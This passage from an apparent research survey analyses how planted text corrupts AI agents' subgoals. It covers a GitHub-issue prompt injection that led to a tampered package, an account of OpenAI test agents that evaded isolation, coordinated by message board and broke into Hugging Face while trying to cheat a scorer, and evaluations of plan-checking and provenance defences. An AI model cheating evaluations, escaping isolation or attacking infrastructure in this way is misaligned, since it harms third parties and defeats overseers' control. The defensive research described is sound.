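The evidence is strong enough to treat this chain of events as a probable case of contamination. The planted text presented an extra installation as preparation for the sorting, and a stranger who files an issue has no authority to add that step. But nobody has published a record of the agent performing the installation on the real project, so accounts that treat the whole sequence as established overstate the evidence.

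The altered package was available for about eight hours on 17 February and installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though the number of computers affected may differ. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

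Rizwan calls the effect on users low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody accessed user data. Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating. The two assessments differ because the actual damage was small, but the attacker could have put almost anything in the package. Willison (2026) points out that the attacker chose not to do anything more dangerous. The same weakness also exposed the credentials for Cline's much more widely used editor extensions. Cline replaced those on 9 February, but it deleted the wrong credential for the command-line package and left the exposed one working.

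This case supports the objection more than the argument. If the reconstruction is right, the corruption barely spread through a plan. One added step in one agent's task was enough, and ordinary software carried out the later steps. The corruption reached thousands of downloads because the added step ran next to a publishing system, a connection that the agent's list of permissions did not show.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

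In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, requires each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. Many of its 898 tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have not been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

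The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level access to one of the company's clusters of machines.

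In this attack, the same subgoal appeared in hundreds of separate runs, each with its own task, whereas in the invoice plan corruption passes from one subgoal to the next. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that originated with this agent. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so the shared aim had displaced the one OpenAI gave them.

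The agents did much of this because they shared a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer would accept, but they held back because they thought it would also check their records to see how they had got those answers. METR understands that OpenAI never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. The investigators' conclusions call for caution because the records were so long that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

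The aim arose from the agents' own planning when they faced tasks they could not do, not from an outside attacker, so it falls outside the definition of contamination, which excludes subgoals that agents invent themselves. The agents that joined later are harder to classify. OpenAI lists messages that made other models "deviate from their goal" among the causes, and METR says that agents may have taken requests from their peers as instructions. A peer has no authority over another agent's task, so if a peer's message determined what a newcomer did, that newcomer's subgoal, considered separately from the original aim, was contaminated.

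METR found, however, that the newcomers recognised the attack as outside their task and joined because they expected it to help with cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93% were ones no model had solved, so most of these agents probably had their own reasons to cheat. The messages gave them a method and collaborators. "Contamination" is therefore the wrong word for the event as a whole, and blocking text from outsiders would not have removed its cause.

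The conditions were unusual. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's later experiments, using the setup from its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The case of the 700 agents shows how far a shared subgoal can spread, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

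The incident is also relevant to the claim that a long chain gives people more chances to notice a problem, because people did notice signs of trouble. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents using an internal server as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, and they took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to it.

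## Checking subgoals against the user's goal

In the Hugging Face case, people could respond only after the agents had acted. A check on the plan can happen before a worker starts on a subgoal. There are three such checks, and a plan can pass one and fail another.

### Three kinds of check

- **Safety check:** is this subgoal harmful or forbidden in itself?
- **Goal check:** does this subgoal serve the user's goal?
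- **Plan check:** is the whole plan acceptable, including the order of its subgoals, who carries out each one and what is missing?

The first two examine one subgoal at a time. The table gives the results one would expect for some corruptions of the invoice plan.

| Corruption | Safety check | Goal check | Plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "email the register to an outside address" | May catch it | Should catch it | Should catch it |
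| Adds "take new bank details from the attached notice" | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it if a rule says where bank details may come from |
| Removes the bank check | Has nothing to examine | Has nothing to examine | Catches it if the checker knows that the company requires this step |
| Lets payment start before the bank check ends | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the checker looks at the order |
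| Puts a false account number into a correct plan | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The plan check does best, but only when the checker knows rules that the user's request doesn't mention, such as the one on bank details.

A check of the whole plan can also miss a single bad step. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes between whether each action serves the user's goal and whether the agent's actions as a whole do. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes, and the assistant records the sound in the room. The recording might pick up useful mentions of ingredients, and the run as a whole still leads to recipes, but asking for recipes does not authorise the recording. A goal check that tests only whether a step is helpful could also miss this problem.

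### How a goal check works

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early goal check. A language model extracts every instruction it can find in the user's messages, the agent's own plans and the output of tools. It then scores each instruction *e* from the agent or a tool against each task *t*<sub>j</sub> that the user set. The score *c* runs from 0 (no contribution) to 1, and the total is

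*C*(*e*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> *c*(*e*, *t*<sub>j</sub>).

If the user wants to book a meeting room, looking up which rooms are free scores highly. Searching recent files for a budget the user wants to share gets a middling score because the search may fail. When the total is zero, the shield blocks the tool call and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of what the user asked for.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and checker, the shield cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. It also raised the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50.08% to 69.79%, and raised it slightly when there was no attack. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, on one benchmark, against attacks written in advance.

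The zero threshold is lenient, since an instruction passes if it contributes anything. "Take new bank details from the attached notice" would pass, because paying a supplier requires its bank details.

Another version, AlignmentCheck, has a larger model follow the agent's reasoning and stop the run if the aim changes. It belongs to a set of open-source security tools that Meta uses in its own products, described in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). In their example, an AI travel agent reads a poisoned review site and begins to summarise the user's chat history, which is an obvious change of subject. A corrupted subgoal that stays on the subject would be much harder for the monitor to notice, and Chennabasappa and colleagues still call the tool experimental.

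### Harm from innocent steps

Some plans pass the first two checks and fail the third. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues looked for such plans in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper from a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In one scenario, an employee asks for customer account data on a cloud dashboard so that board members can follow the figures on their own devices. The orchestrator writes three subgoals: extract the records, reformat them for the dashboard, and publish them with regular updates. Each subgoal is routine office work, but together they put customers' personal data in an external workspace without the approval that the company's privacy rules require.

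Here the request itself goes too far, so the problem is the user's misuse or carelessness, not contamination. But planted text could produce the same combination by adding the publishing step to a plan that needed only the other two steps.

Ahad and colleagues had a language model write 14 such requests in finance, security and human resources. The orchestrator, gpt-oss-20b, turned each into a plan of three subgoals. Neither of the two safety classifiers that served as the main filter flagged any of the 42 subgoals, and all 42 passed a goal check modelled on AlignmentCheck. The goal check's result was correct, because it tests whether a subgoal serves the user's request, and every subgoal did.

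The researchers then gave each whole plan to a verifier, a small language model that had to name the company rule the plan broke. It flagged 10 of the 14 plans and was uncertain about the other four. It passed all eight of the clean plans it received. (They had prepared ten clean requests, but the orchestrator produced no plan for two of them.)

The paper reports this as detecting all ten confirmed attacks, but it counts a plan as a confirmed attack only if the verifier calls it unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed one. The detection rate of 10 out of 14 is more useful, though it is also uncertain because another language model decided which plans broke the rules. That model judged that all 14 did, but it also objected to 5 of 14 rewritten requests that complied with the rules.

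The verifier's confidence was also often too low for automatic rejection. Ahad and colleagues suggest rejecting a plan automatically when confidence exceeds 0.85, and only four of the 14 plans reached that level. A person would have to review the rest of the flagged plans, including two with a confidence below 0.25. The verifier did pass the five compliant versions that the other model had wrongly flagged. Including those, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean plans, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a quarter.

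A better check on single subgoals might still solve the problem, although Ahad and colleagues claim to prove that none could. Their definition of an attack requires every subgoal to pass the classifiers in use, so the proof shows only that those classifiers miss it. When they asked a language model to look for violations in single steps, it found one in each of the 14 plans, and the step that sent the data out often looked suspicious by itself. The results are therefore better evidence that simple classifiers are weak than that a plan check is needed.

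In principle, a checker still needs to see more than one step of a plan. "Publish the dashboard" may be fine after a subgoal that extracts sales totals but illegal after one that extracts customers' names, and a checker that sees only the publishing step cannot distinguish the two cases. A few fixed rules about where data comes from and where it goes flagged 12 of the 14 plans and none of the eight clean ones, slightly better than the verifier. These results come from simulated agents, so the rates could be quite different in a working company system.

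### A planner and its critic on one model

Companies that add a plan check often run it on the model they already use. *PlanFlip* argues that this gives little protection, because a critic that shares the planner's model will share its mistakes. The paper tested a system whose planner, worker and critic all run on the same model. The critic reviews the plan and the worker's results, then labels the plan aligned, drifted or unsafe.

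The study covers nine models and 3,479 runs on four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code and a travel plan. The planted text corrupts the plan in one of four ways:

- **Goal substitution** gives a false account of what the user really wants.
- **Priority inversion** invents a requirement that some other step come first.
- **Context pollution** supplies false facts.
- **Role confusion** gives the agent a false role with its own restrictions.

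*PlanFlip* also tries two defences. Its goal check asks the planner's own model to score each subgoal against the user's goal and flags the plan if the average falls below 0.4. Its comparison check asks a model from another family to write a plan for the same goal without seeing the planted text. It then measures the difference between the two plans π and π′ as

*d*(π, π′) / max(|π|, |π′|),

where *d* is the number of changes needed to turn one plan into the other and |π| is a plan's length. Identical plans score 0 and completely different ones score 1. A score above 0.4 raises an alarm.

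In the study, GPT-5 is the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 0.68. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B have a "blind spot", because attacks change their plans but their critics approve nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, resists every attack.

The table shows results for five of the nine models, averaged over the four tasks. Results for attacked runs are also averaged over the four kinds of corruption. Clean runs also have a difference score, which apparently measures how much a model's plans vary without an attack.

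| Model | Critic's alarms, clean runs | Critic's alarms, attacked runs | Plan difference, clean runs | Plan difference, attacked runs | Goal check's alarms, attacked runs | Comparison check's alarms, attacked runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 68% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0% | 57% | 0.07 | 0.58 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 43% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 13% | 94% |
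| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |

### What PlanFlip's success rate counts

*PlanFlip* counts an attack as successful when the critic calls the plan drifted or unsafe, so an attack that the critic misses counts as a failure. GPT-5's attack success rate of 0.68 therefore means that its critic flagged 68% of attacked plans. If anything, this reflects well on GPT-5, because the rate measures detection rather than undetected harm.

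The figure also doesn't show that more capable models are easier to attack, although the paper concludes that they are. GPT-5 both wrote and judged the plans, so a high rate could come from worse plans or from a critic that catches more problems. It could also come from a critic that objects too often, since GPT-5's objected to 52% of clean travel plans. Attacks increased the difference between GPT-5's plans by 0.20, the smallest increase among the four models in the table whose plans changed at all. A small increase doesn't make GPT-5 safe, because changing one step can do more damage than changing five.

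That definition can't apply when the study removes the critic, because there are no verdicts to count. The study reports that the success rate then rises to 1.00 for every model, so this figure must use a different definition. The apparent benefit of having a critic therefore comes from comparing two different quantities.

### Does a shared model cause the blind spot?

The evidence for a blind spot in GPT-4o is fairly good. Its plans changed much more under attack than they normally vary, yet its critic flagged attacked plans no more often than clean ones. To find out whether the changes mattered, *PlanFlip* had two other models rate how well the plans fitted the user's goal, using 200 runs from GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Clean plans scored 1.00, while attacked plans that the critic had approved averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama.

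The evidence that sharing a model causes this is weaker. GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus each also served as both planner and critic, and as critics they flagged more than half of the attacked plans.

One of the two "independent" judges was Llama-3.3-70B, the same model used in one of the attacked systems. According to the paper, both judges gave the attacked plans lower scores. If so, Llama detected problems as a judge that it had missed as a critic, which suggests that the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Another result supports this. When the researchers simply asked each planner's model to critique its own plan, Llama caught between 30% and 100% of attacks, depending on the kind. (The paper's text gives this figure as zero, which conflicts with its own results table.) GPT-4o missed almost all of them.

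*PlanFlip* did not run the direct test, which would change only the critic's model and keep the same planner. The comparison check uses a different model, but also a different method, and its reference planner never sees the planted text. A second plan from the original planner's model, written without that text, might have exposed the attack just as well.

### Alarms about plans that did not change

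A more basic problem is that the comparison check flagged every attacked DeepSeek-R1 plan, although by the study's own measure the attacks had not changed those plans at all. The paper counts these flags as detections, but they look like false alarms caused by two models planning the same task differently. Alternatively, the software may have failed to read DeepSeek-R1's plans, since empty plans would be identical to one another and completely different from any reference plan.

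*PlanFlip* does not report how often either defence raises false alarms on clean plans. This matters because a checker that objected to every plan would have a detection rate of 100%. The comparison check could have a high false-alarm rate, since clean financial-report plans from o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model, differed from one another by 0.54 on average, above the 0.4 that triggers an alarm. Plans from two different models would probably differ even more.

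The headline claim is that the two defences together beat three simpler ones in 15 of 16 tests, but in the printed results they win 11, tie two and lose three. Four of the 11 wins come from the unexplained DeepSeek-R1 alarms, which also inflate this comparison.

The goal check has a different fault. It averages the subgoals' scores, so a plan can pass even if one subgoal doesn't serve the user's goal. Suppose planted text adds an eighth subgoal to the invoice plan, to email the register to an outsider. If the seven genuine subgoals score 1 and the new one scores 0, the average is 0.88, far above the threshold of 0.4. Even a plan with four useless subgoals out of eight would pass, with an average of 0.5. Using the lowest score instead of the average would fix this, but it would also cause more false alarms.

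### Two checkers with the same weakness

Even though *PlanFlip* does not establish the cause of the blind spot, its worry about shared mistakes is sound. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of corrupted plans. If their errors are independent, both miss the same plan only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors coincide, they jointly miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, if the miss rates are *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the joint rate is

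*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)).

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of corrupted plans, or about one in 18, get past both. A company that assumed the misses were independent would expect only one in 100 to do so.

*PlanFlip* reports how often its two defences caught attacks separately and together, which allows a rough test of whether their errors are independent. Under priority inversion on GPT-4o, the goal check missed 25% of attacks and the comparison check missed 11%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 3% of attacks, but both missed 9%. Under role confusion, the goal check missed 75% and the comparison check missed 29%, and using them together still missed 29%. The two checks ran on different models, so using different models does not guarantee independent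 errors.

Developers can also give checkers different inputs. If the planner and the critic both read the attacker's notice, it may mislead both, even if they run on different models. If the critic sees only the user's request and the plan, the notice can affect it only through the plan's wording. But the critic may then lack the information to recognise a legitimate change, such as the archive search.

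### False alarms in long plans

Checking every subgoal creates many chances to interrupt a plan with nothing wrong with it. If false alarms are independent, the earlier formula for errors in long tasks also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean plan. With a 2% false-alarm rate per subgoal, that chance is 45% for a plan with 30 subgoals and 13% for the seven-step invoice plan. To interrupt no more than 5% of clean plans with 30 subgoals, the checker could object to only about one clean subgoal in 600.

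Correlation between false alarms has the opposite effect, reducing the number of clean plans interrupted. If the same odd phrase triggers a false alarm at every subgoal of some clean plans and at none in the others, the checker interrupts only 2% of clean plans. A single check of the whole plan with a 2% false-alarm rate would also interrupt 2% of them, which is an argument for checking whole plans even when the steps are easy to judge separately.

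Alarms are less informative because most plans are clean. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is corrupted and each plan has 30 subgoals. If the checker never misses the corrupted subgoal but has a 2% chance of flagging each clean one, it will interrupt about 454 of the 999 clean plans, so only one alarm in 455 will be genuine. A clerk who receives alarms like these will soon approve the flagged plans without reading them.

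Detection rates therefore mean little without false-alarm rates. Chennabasappa and colleagues report both for PromptGuard 2, a filter in the same toolkit as AlignmentCheck that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. In a private English-language test, the larger version caught 97.5% of such attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts. At that false-alarm rate, an agent that passes 30 harmless documents through a filter would have at least one rejected 26% of the time.

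When Jia and colleagues' shield raises an alarm, it sends feedback to the agent, which can then revise its step. A false alarm may therefore only require a second attempt, which may be why the shield did not reduce the number of clean tasks the agent completed. The design would be less suitable for a bank payment, because the agent might keep rewording the step until the checker accepts it.

### Vague goals

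A vague user goal gives the checker little basis for rejecting subgoals. If the user asks the agent to pay last month's matching invoices, a subgoal to send the supplier register to an auditor clearly does not belong. If the user asks it to sort out the company's supplier payments, that subgoal might belong, and so might subgoals to change bank details or payment terms. The checker can accept such subgoals and let more attacks through, or reject them and interrupt more legitimate work.

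Sometimes a user's request leaves all the subgoals to a document. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list, which are paying an electricity bill and buying groceries. If someone else adds a third task, completing it fits the request as well as completing the other two does. To detect the addition, the checker would have to know who wrote each item, and it can't learn that from the user's request.

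The plan-injection tests described earlier fit this account, since inserted steps changed the agents' opinions far more often than their answers to factual questions. The figures in *PlanFlip* don't settle whether concrete tasks are safer. *PlanFlip* claims they are, because Qwen-Plus had a lower attack success rate on travel plans (0.44) than on financial reports (0.81). But a lower rate in that study means the critic raised fewer alarms, so if concrete goals made corruption easier to spot, the rate for travel should have been higher. It was higher for GPT-5, at about 0.96, but the critic also objected to half of the clean travel plans.

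An accounts office can make the check easier by making a vague request specific before the agent reads any outside text. It might list the invoices the request covers, the actions the agent may take and the people it may contact. The user then has to approve the list, and a task that depends on what the documents contain will still need exceptions.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from attacks written by people who hadn't seen the defence, but a real attacker can try again after an attack fails. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their shield may be vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it, because it relies on a language model to extract and score instructions.

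In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences against fixed attacks and against attacks that adjusted to the agent's behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. On a small Llama model, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable.

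The seven defences either look for signs of an injection in the text the agent reads or train the model to ignore instructions in that text. None of them checks the agent's subgoals against the user's goal, and an attacker can try to get around them by rewording the injection while keeping its aim. He et al. argue that the user's request is a better reference point because the attacker cannot rewrite it.

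Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to reason before each action about whether anything it has just read is an attempt to redirect it, and whether its next tool calls follow from the user's request alone. A second model generates attacks for the training and earns a reward for finding new strategies, so that the agent doesn't just learn to recognise a few types of attack.

In an early experiment on Qwen3-4B, one kind of adaptive attack succeeded 57.5% of the time against the untrained model and 40% after ordinary training on attacks. Adding the goal reasoning lowered this to 27.5%. The resulting agent completed 54.6% of clean tasks, down from 61.9% before any training.

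The full method did much better. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no single kind reached 10%. With 40 cases per attack, those averages would be seven and nine successes out of 240. Both models are small, and a company that rents a model from a provider may not be able to retrain it. The method also requires actions to follow from the request alone, which is poorly suited to tasks such as the to-do list, where the instructions have to come from a document.

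Tool-Guard, the defence against poisoned tool descriptions, was also effective. Shi and colleagues found that attacks using automated search had low success rates against it, and that reworded descriptions never succeeded. They suggest this is because the attacker's aims conflict, since the description has to be explicit enough to steer the planner, but the resulting action has to look like a natural step towards the user's goal.

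That conflict is weaker when the harmful step is one the task normally includes. A bank transfer doesn't normally involve sending account details to a stranger, but paying an invoice could plausibly involve taking new bank details from a notice that appears to come from the supplier. A guardrail in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) looks for traceable evidence in the agent's context to support each proposed tool call. A checker could easily find the attacker's notice as evidence for the new bank details, but it would also have to determine who wrote the notice and whether that person may decide where the company sends its money.

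## Recording where subgoals came from and undoing their effects

To find out who wrote the notice, a checker needs a record of how the plan took shape. A subgoal's provenance is a record of the inputs and decisions that put it in the plan, so that someone can check whether their authors had the authority. It also covers the payments, messages and stored entries that resulted from the subgoal, which someone has to revisit if the subgoal turns out to be corrupted.

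### Older records of reasons

Researchers in automated planning and reasoning worked on both questions long before language models. In *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991), McAllester and Rosenblitt described a planner that leaves its steps unordered until it has a reason to order them. It stores the purpose of a step as a causal link, written

*s* —*p*→ *w*,

which means that step *s* is in the plan to make condition *p* true for step *w*. If another step could make *p* false in between, the planner has to move that step before *s* or after *w*. In the invoice plan, a causal link would run from subgoal 4 to subgoal 5, with the condition "a contact already on file has confirmed the account". If planted text removed subgoal 4, the payment would still need that condition and no step would supply it. The payment's own record would therefore reveal a removal that a check on single subgoals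 misses.

Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that stores each belief with one or more justifications. A justification is valid when the program holds every belief on the justification's list *I* and none on its list *O*. The program keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is valid. When a justification fails, the program withdraws every conclusion that depended on it, except those with other valid support. If the accounts office learns that a notice was false, it should withdraw the new account number, unless the supplier also confirmed the change through a phone number the company already had.

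Doyle also ruled out circular support, which the corrupted invoice run leaves in the register. The supplier's new phone number is recorded there because the bank check succeeded, and the check succeeded because someone answered that number.

An agent can't watch everything that might change while it works. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that watches the facts behind its decisions, including those that made it reject an alternative. For example, an agent that searches the archive because the purchasing system is down would watch for that system to come back.

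In all three designs, the program records its reasons in a formal language as it makes each decision. A language model writes both its plan and any reasons for it as text, and those reasons may not match what actually influenced the model.

### What a record must hold

A useful record for a language-model agent has at least four parts, shown here for subgoal X, which the attacker's note added to the invoice plan.

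| Part of the record | Entry for X |
|---|---|
| Source | A note in one invoice and the attached notice |
| Authority | The sender of an invoice may propose a new account but may not confirm it |
| Decision influenced | When replanning, the planner added X and made subgoal 4 wait for it |
| Steps that depend on it | Subgoals 4, 5, 6 and 7, the supplier's entry in the register, and next month's bank check |

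Software can collect most of this while the agent runs, but the authority entry comes from the rules of the accounts office, which no log of the run contains. The record has to cover planning decisions as well as subgoals, because a removed subgoal has no entry of its own.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, distinguishes what influenced a step from what supports it. A false entry in memory can cause an action without justifying it. The attacker's notice influenced the choice of account in this way, so recording it simply as "evidence" would make the payment look better justified than it was.

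### Why the trail disappears

Ordinary software can track untrusted data by marking it and copying the mark whenever the data moves from one variable to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent breaks this method.

First, paraphrasing can hide a source's influence on what an agent writes. In one example, hidden text on a web page leads a research agent to write a memo that reveals, in the agent's own words, confidential details of a patient's cancer treatment. A search of the memo for phrases copied from the page finds none.

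A source can also influence a choice without supplying any of its content. Their example is a poisoned search result that makes an agent send its findings to an outside address when it should have run some code, though the address itself comes from the planted text. The note claiming that the company had already verified a supplier's bank details is a clearer example. If the planner drops the check because of the note, the plan contains no trace of it.

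The third is memory, which can put a source and its effect in different sessions, so the later session's log begins with an ordinary retrieval.

A cautious developer could mark everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as depending on that text. This would miss very little, but soon everything would be marked, a problem known as label creep. In the accounts office, every step after subgoal 1 would be marked as depending on every invoice, so nobody could tell from the record which payment to recall. Recent systems try to be more selective, and differ mainly in who or what identifies the sources.

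### NeuroTaint

NeuroTaint, a system by Cai and colleagues, reconstructs influence after a run. While the agent works, it builds a graph with a node for each tool call. When the agent writes text to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with the text and restores them when the agent retrieves the text, even in a later session.

The analysis begins at each sensitive tool call, such as sending an email, and compares its contents with every untrusted source that could have reached it. It starts with the cheapest test:

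1. Does a unique code, which the software added to the source text when the agent read it, appear in the call?
2. Does the call share wording with the source?
3. Is its meaning similar to that of the whole source?
4. Is its meaning similar to that of any short passage in the source?

The last test is for long pages in which one planted sentence would hardly affect the overall meaning. If all four tests find nothing, a language model compares the agent's real history with a copy in which neutral text replaces the source, and predicts whether the agent would still make the call. This is the counterfactual test from the definition of contamination, except that the model predicts the result instead of running the agent again. Because it replaces one source at a time, it can miss two invoices that carry the same false note.

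Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted text was meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, NeuroTaint caught 187 of these 200 scenarios and wrongly flagged 16 of the 200 clean ones. It found all 75 cases where code, wording or a recognisable passage from the source survived, 75 of the 85 that depended on overall meaning, and 37 of the 40 where the source influenced only the decision. FIDES, an earlier system, largely treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. It caught 108 and wrongly flagged 106, no better than guessing.

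The true false-alarm rate could be well above 8%. The usual threshold for similar meaning was 0.60, but the paper gives a stricter one, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If those are the policies for the clean scenarios, the detector was relying on advance information about which cases were clean.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint caught only 52% to 55% of the cases, partly because these models ignored some of the planted text. The labels describe what each scenario was designed to do, so an attack that failed early still counts as a miss, and the results don't show how many of the misses were real.

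NeuroTaint also does not distinguish legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. It could flag the error message that led to the archive search as readily as the attacker's note. Cai and colleagues suggest passing the flagged cases to a second model. When Opus 4.6 reviewed all 203, it rejected all 16 false alarms and confirmed 179 of the 187 genuine cases.

### AgentArmor

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from ByteDance that builds its record during the run, so that it can stop a tool call before it happens. At each step, a language model reads the earlier prompts, the tool outputs and the agent's stated reasoning, then identifies which of them led to the choice of tool and which supplied each detail of the call.

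Keeping these two links separate helps because they roughly correspond to a contaminated subgoal and a poisoned value. If a notice leads the agent to email the register to a stranger, the notice is linked to the choice of the email tool. If it only supplies a false account number for a payment the user wanted, it is linked to the payment's recipient.

AgentArmor also keeps a registry of each tool's side effects, which the log may not show. Copying a code repository, for instance, creates a folder on the computer that the tool's output may not mention. Anyone undoing a run needs this information. If an update to the supplier register also changed a copy in another department, a repair based on the agent's log alone would miss that copy.

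The system then labels each node in the graph by how much its sources are trusted and applies rules to the labels, a method covered in the next section. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the system detected 93% of successful attacks and raised false alarms in 2% of harmless cases. With GPT-4o-mini, it detected 85%, with false alarms in 8% overall and up to 19% for one version of the attack.

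AgentArmor did worst on the simplest attacks, detecting 40% of those that succeeded against GPT-4o. Only 4% succeeded without any defence, so the 40% figure is based on few cases. Wang, Liu and colleagues trace the misses to tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a file, such as a landlord's notices. AgentArmor then treats the file's contents as authorised. A setting that forbids this catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. The README with instructions to install software and copy passwords poses the same problem. A record can show that the file led to a step, but the user's permission may not have covered that step.

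The model that infers the links also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker might mislead it. The process is also slow. A run took about 21 seconds, and 70% of that time was spent building the graph.

### Agent-Sentry

An agent could report its own sources. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds extra fields to every tool call, where the agent must state where each detail came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. The software removes these fields before the tool runs.

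The weakness is that planted text may already control the agent, as Sequeira and colleagues assume can happen. Their software therefore cross-checks the agent's reports. If the agent claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, the software looks for it there. It also searches the untrusted texts, in case the agent credits the user with an account number that came from an email. If it can't identify the stated source, it treats the source as unknown. Sequeira and colleagues accept that these checks only reduce the dependence on self-reporting. The software can easily search for an account number, but it can't look up the agent's reason for adding a subgoal.

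The software then uses up to three stages to decide whether each action may go ahead. First, a classifier compares the action's pattern of sources with patterns from earlier runs. If the classifier can't settle the case, the software checks whether the values are on a list of familiar ones and came from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions, which made up about 3% of the total in the main test.

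That test used 5,380 recorded runs from seven kinds of agent, of which 3,299 were clean and 2,081 contained a successful injection. Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of the clean runs. For tasks in AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, the abstract reports that it blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of clean runs, but the researchers fitted and tested that version's rules on the same runs. On held-out runs, the better of two versions blocked 93.2% of attacks and wrongly stopped 12.9% of clean runs.

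The patterns also depend on how users phrase their requests. A version trained only on the larger set wrongly stopped 36% of clean runs on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. Users in those tasks often leave every detail to a document, and a classifier trained mostly on requests that contain some of the details can misclassify this as an attack.

On the larger set, the language-model judge did nearly as well by itself when its prompt was carefully tuned, blocking 95.4% of attacks and wrongly stopping 2% of clean runs. With an untuned prompt, it blocked 75.5% of attacks and wrongly stopped 18% of clean runs. The earlier stages therefore add little accuracy over a well-tuned judge, but they cut the time per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 and reduce dependence on the prompt.

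| System | What identifies the sources | Test | Attacks or influences caught | Clean cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | Text comparison, then a model's prediction | Own benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini | 93.5% | 8% |
| AgentArmor | A second model | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 93% | 2% |
| AgentArmor | A second model | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 8% |
| Agent-Sentry | The agent, with cross-checks | Own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% |
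| Agent-Sentry | The agent, with cross-checks | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-back runs | 93.2% | 12.9% |

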